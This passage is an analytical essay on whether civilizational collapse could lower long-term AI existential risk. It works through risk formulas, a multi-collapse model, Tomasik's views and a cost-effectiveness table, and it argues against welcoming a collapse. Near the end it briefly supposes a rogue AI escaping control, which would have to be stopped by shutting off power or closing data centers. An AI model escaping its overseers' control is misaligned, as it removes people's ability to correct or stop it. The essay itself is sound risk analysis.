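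The model also cannot represent a collapse that improves the long-term future. Every input for lost potential is above zero, and the poll offered ranges from "less than 0.1%" upwards. The break-even formula shows what this rules out. With *r* at 95% and *s* at 2%, the share of potential lost in a collapse is

1 − 0.931 × (1 − *p*₂) / (1 − *p*₁)

If both attempts are equally dangerous, the loss is 7%, the same as Sandberg's average. If the risk is 10% in the first attempt and 20% in the second, the loss is 17%, close to the poll's. But if the risk falls from 50% to 40%, the loss is minus 12%, meaning the collapse raises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by about an eighth.

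This gap would be serious in a model of whether to prevent a collapse. It matters less for the preparations the team studied, which would help only after a collapse. By then the first attempt would be over, and *p*₁ would no longer affect the outcome. Anything that made recovery more likely or the second attempt safer would be worthwhile, however dangerous the first attempt had been.

Preparation might speed up recovery, which could be a drawback if a long delay would make AI safer. The drawback would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit. If preparation raised the chance of recovery from 95% to 99%, the risk of the second attempt would have to rise from 30% to about 33% before the preparation did more harm than good.

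### What has dated since 2021?

The biggest change is in beliefs about AI. Denkenberger and colleagues described the AI of the time as able to do only specific tasks, such as playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is no longer true of the leading models. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, gives their AI calculation in more detail and raises some of the inputs. The calculation combines two estimates of AI risk. The first multiplies a total existential risk of 16% by AI's 26% share of it, which gives about 4%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. With two-thirds of the weight on the first, the average is about 5%.

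Leaving out the possible benefit of a collapse was harmless at an AI risk of 5%, because under the middle assumptions in the first table, even a perfectly safe second attempt at AI would not make up for the chance of non-recovery. It would be a major omission for someone who puts the risk at 50%.

The 2022 study also assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time risky systems exist. The field has grown a lot since then, so that number may already be too low. A larger field would reduce the value of each additional researcher, though a higher AI risk would increase it.

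Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner weaken the case for preparing for a collapse. In the 2022 study, Denkenberger and colleagues point out that AGI would make food preparations useless by either destroying humanity or providing much better technology. If advanced AI were five years away, preparations that would otherwise be useful for 20 years would have only a quarter of their expected value. This reduction is too large if MacAskill is right that a collapse could still happen after people had built advanced AI safely.

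### What if civilization collapses repeatedly?

Arepo has also modelled a future with many possible collapses. The model puts civilization in one of several states: preindustrial, industrial, dangerous, settled on more than one planet, settled around more than one star, or extinct. A dangerous civilization can destroy itself and has no settlements elsewhere that would survive. Each state has probabilities for which state comes next. As before, success means reaching other stars, so recovering today's technology is only a step towards it.

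In the simplest version, the probabilities are the same after every collapse. In another, they get worse, mainly because resources run out. Arepo's example is phosphorus, which crops need and nothing can replace. Known reserves might last 260 to 1,390 years at the present rate of use, enough for perhaps 2 to 14 civilizations that each spent 100 to 200 years in the dangerous state. A third version tracks progress year by year, so even a deep recession matters a little, because it keeps people in danger for longer.

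To see how much it matters if each attempt is harder, suppose that a civilization in the dangerous state has a 60% chance of success, a 20% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of collapse, and that 95% of collapses end in recovery. If *W* is the chance of eventual success and nothing gets harder, then

*W* = 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95 × *W*

so *W* is 74%. Now suppose instead that each collapse makes success 30% less likely in the next attempt and another collapse correspondingly more likely. These numbers are invented, and Arepo's own model has more states.

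| Chance of eventual success | Same chances every time | Each attempt harder |
|---|---|---|
| Before any collapse | 74% | 71% |
| Just after the first collapse | 70% | 56% |
| Just after the second | 70% | 44% |
| Just after the third | 70% | 34% |

If nothing gets harder after a collapse, the collapse reduces the chance of success only through the small risk that civilization never recovers. If each attempt is harder than the last, the first collapse removes more than a fifth of the chance of success, even though almost every civilization recovers. A high chance of recovery is therefore poor evidence that a collapse would do little lasting harm.

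Arepo also allows for the opposite pattern, in which the first few societies to recover are more cautious and have better prospects than today's. A later version of the model gives the present dangerous period its own probabilities, separate from those of later periods, so it could represent a second attempt at AI that was safer or more dangerous than the first. But Arepo deliberately models AI simply, and acknowledges that unusually good or bad AI safety work could change the results considerably.

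The right preparations would depend on why later attempts were harder. If the cause was scarce resources, saving phosphorus and metals for future societies might help more than speeding up their recovery. A nuclear war that destroyed those resources would also be worse for later generations than a pandemic that left them in place.

### Why not welcome a collapse?

Someone could accept a high estimate of AI risk, expect a second attempt at developing AI to be safer, and still have good reasons to oppose a collapse. The deaths would be almost certain, while any estimate of the benefit would depend on guesses about a society that does not exist yet. Most of the people who died would also never have agreed to the exchange.

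In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik considers several possible benefits of catastrophes, such as giving people more time to think about dangerous technology or making survivors care more about suffering. He thinks people should discuss such ideas even when they dislike them, while letting common sense limit the speculation. He still believes people should never support a catastrophe, and he would oppose one whenever doing so required little sacrifice. A person who disregards what nearly everyone else cares about will find it hard to work with them on anything, including AI.

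Letting individuals judge is also a problem, because if everyone who thought a collapse would help felt free to cause one, the outcome would depend on whoever was most mistaken. Suppose 1,000 people each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a collapse would be good. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%.

People who want to stop AI also have much less destructive options than an industrial collapse. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that humanity might cut off its own electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AI. Before an AI escapes, governments could instead close the few data centers able to train the most capable models and leave farms, hospitals and water pumps running.

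### Why does Tomasik separate prevention from recovery?

Tomasik's argument for reducing catastrophic risks applies only to preventing disasters, because prevention avoids the fear and conflict that could lead to a reckless AI race. Disaster shelters and space colonies would not prevent that fear and conflict, since the catastrophe would already have happened.

Tomasik also has a reason that depends on his values. His priority is reducing suffering, and he fears that a civilization that spread through space would create vast amounts of it, so he thinks helping humanity survive could do harm. In 2015 he added a note that he no longer supported work to reduce existential risks other than AI, because some of them, such as engineered diseases, had a real chance of killing everyone. Most people who worry about existential risk want humanity to survive, so they would draw the opposite conclusion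 and count a higher chance of recovery among the best reasons to prepare.

His other objection, which doesn't depend on those values, is that people who expect to survive a disaster may try less hard to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Denkenberger and colleagues thought that having a backup plan could either raise or lower the risk of disaster. Governments might spend less on protecting power grids, but terrorists who wanted to end civilization might give up if they knew about the plan. Both versions of the 2021 model therefore assume no effect on average.

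Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) used evidence from the 1980s to make a rough estimate of moral hazard for nuclear war. When scientists warned that a nuclear winter could kill billions of people instead of hundreds of millions, the expected damage from a war rose about tenfold. Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War continued, which probably reduced the damage they could do by only 10%. If governments respond that weakly to such a large change in the stakes, a food plan would lose only about 1% of its benefit to moral hazard.

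Tomasik makes an exception for recovery measures that keep society stable after smaller disasters. The radio network and food plans might qualify, since they are partly meant to prevent panic and keep people cooperating.

### Which measures make sense under either view?

The table shows how much each of four small improvements would reduce total existential risk, in percentage points, for someone fairly optimistic about the first attempt at AI and for someone pessimistic about it. It assumes a 3% chance of a collapse before advanced AI, which is about what the poll version's 0.3% a year would give over ten years, with *r* at 95% and *s* at 2%.

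| Improvement of one percentage point | Optimist: *p*₁ = 10%, *p*₂ = 20% | Pessimist: *p*₁ = 50%, *p*₂ = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk in the first attempt | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Lower chance of a collapse | 0.16 | −0.06 (risk rises) |
| Lower risk in the second attempt | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Higher chance of recovery | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Making the first attempt safer is by far the most valuable improvement in both columns. For the pessimist, the 3% chance of a collapse lowers existential risk by only about 0.18 percentage points. Reducing the risk of the first attempt from 50% to 49.8% would have the same effect, so even the pessimist has little reason to hope for a collapse and a strong reason to work on AI safety. That work could also make a second attempt safer if its results survived the collapse, which is the purpose of a safety archive.

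The two disagree only about preventing a collapse, and only if they ignore the deaths. Some kinds of prevention should appeal to both. Avoiding a war between great powers would remove a possible cause of collapse and also reduce the pressure to build AI recklessly. Tomasik prefers to work on international cooperation directly, especially over AI, because he sees fewer steps at which the benefit could be lost. Protecting power grids saves lives too, but Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting them against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion for the world.

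Preparing to survive and recover helps under both views, but raising the chance of recovery by one percentage point does only 1/40 to 1/55 as much good as cutting the risk of the first attempt by one point. To compete, preparation would have to cost 1/40 to 1/55 as much per point. The first measures might be that cheap, because by 2021 people had spent less than $100,000 on this kind of preparation, mostly as volunteers' time.
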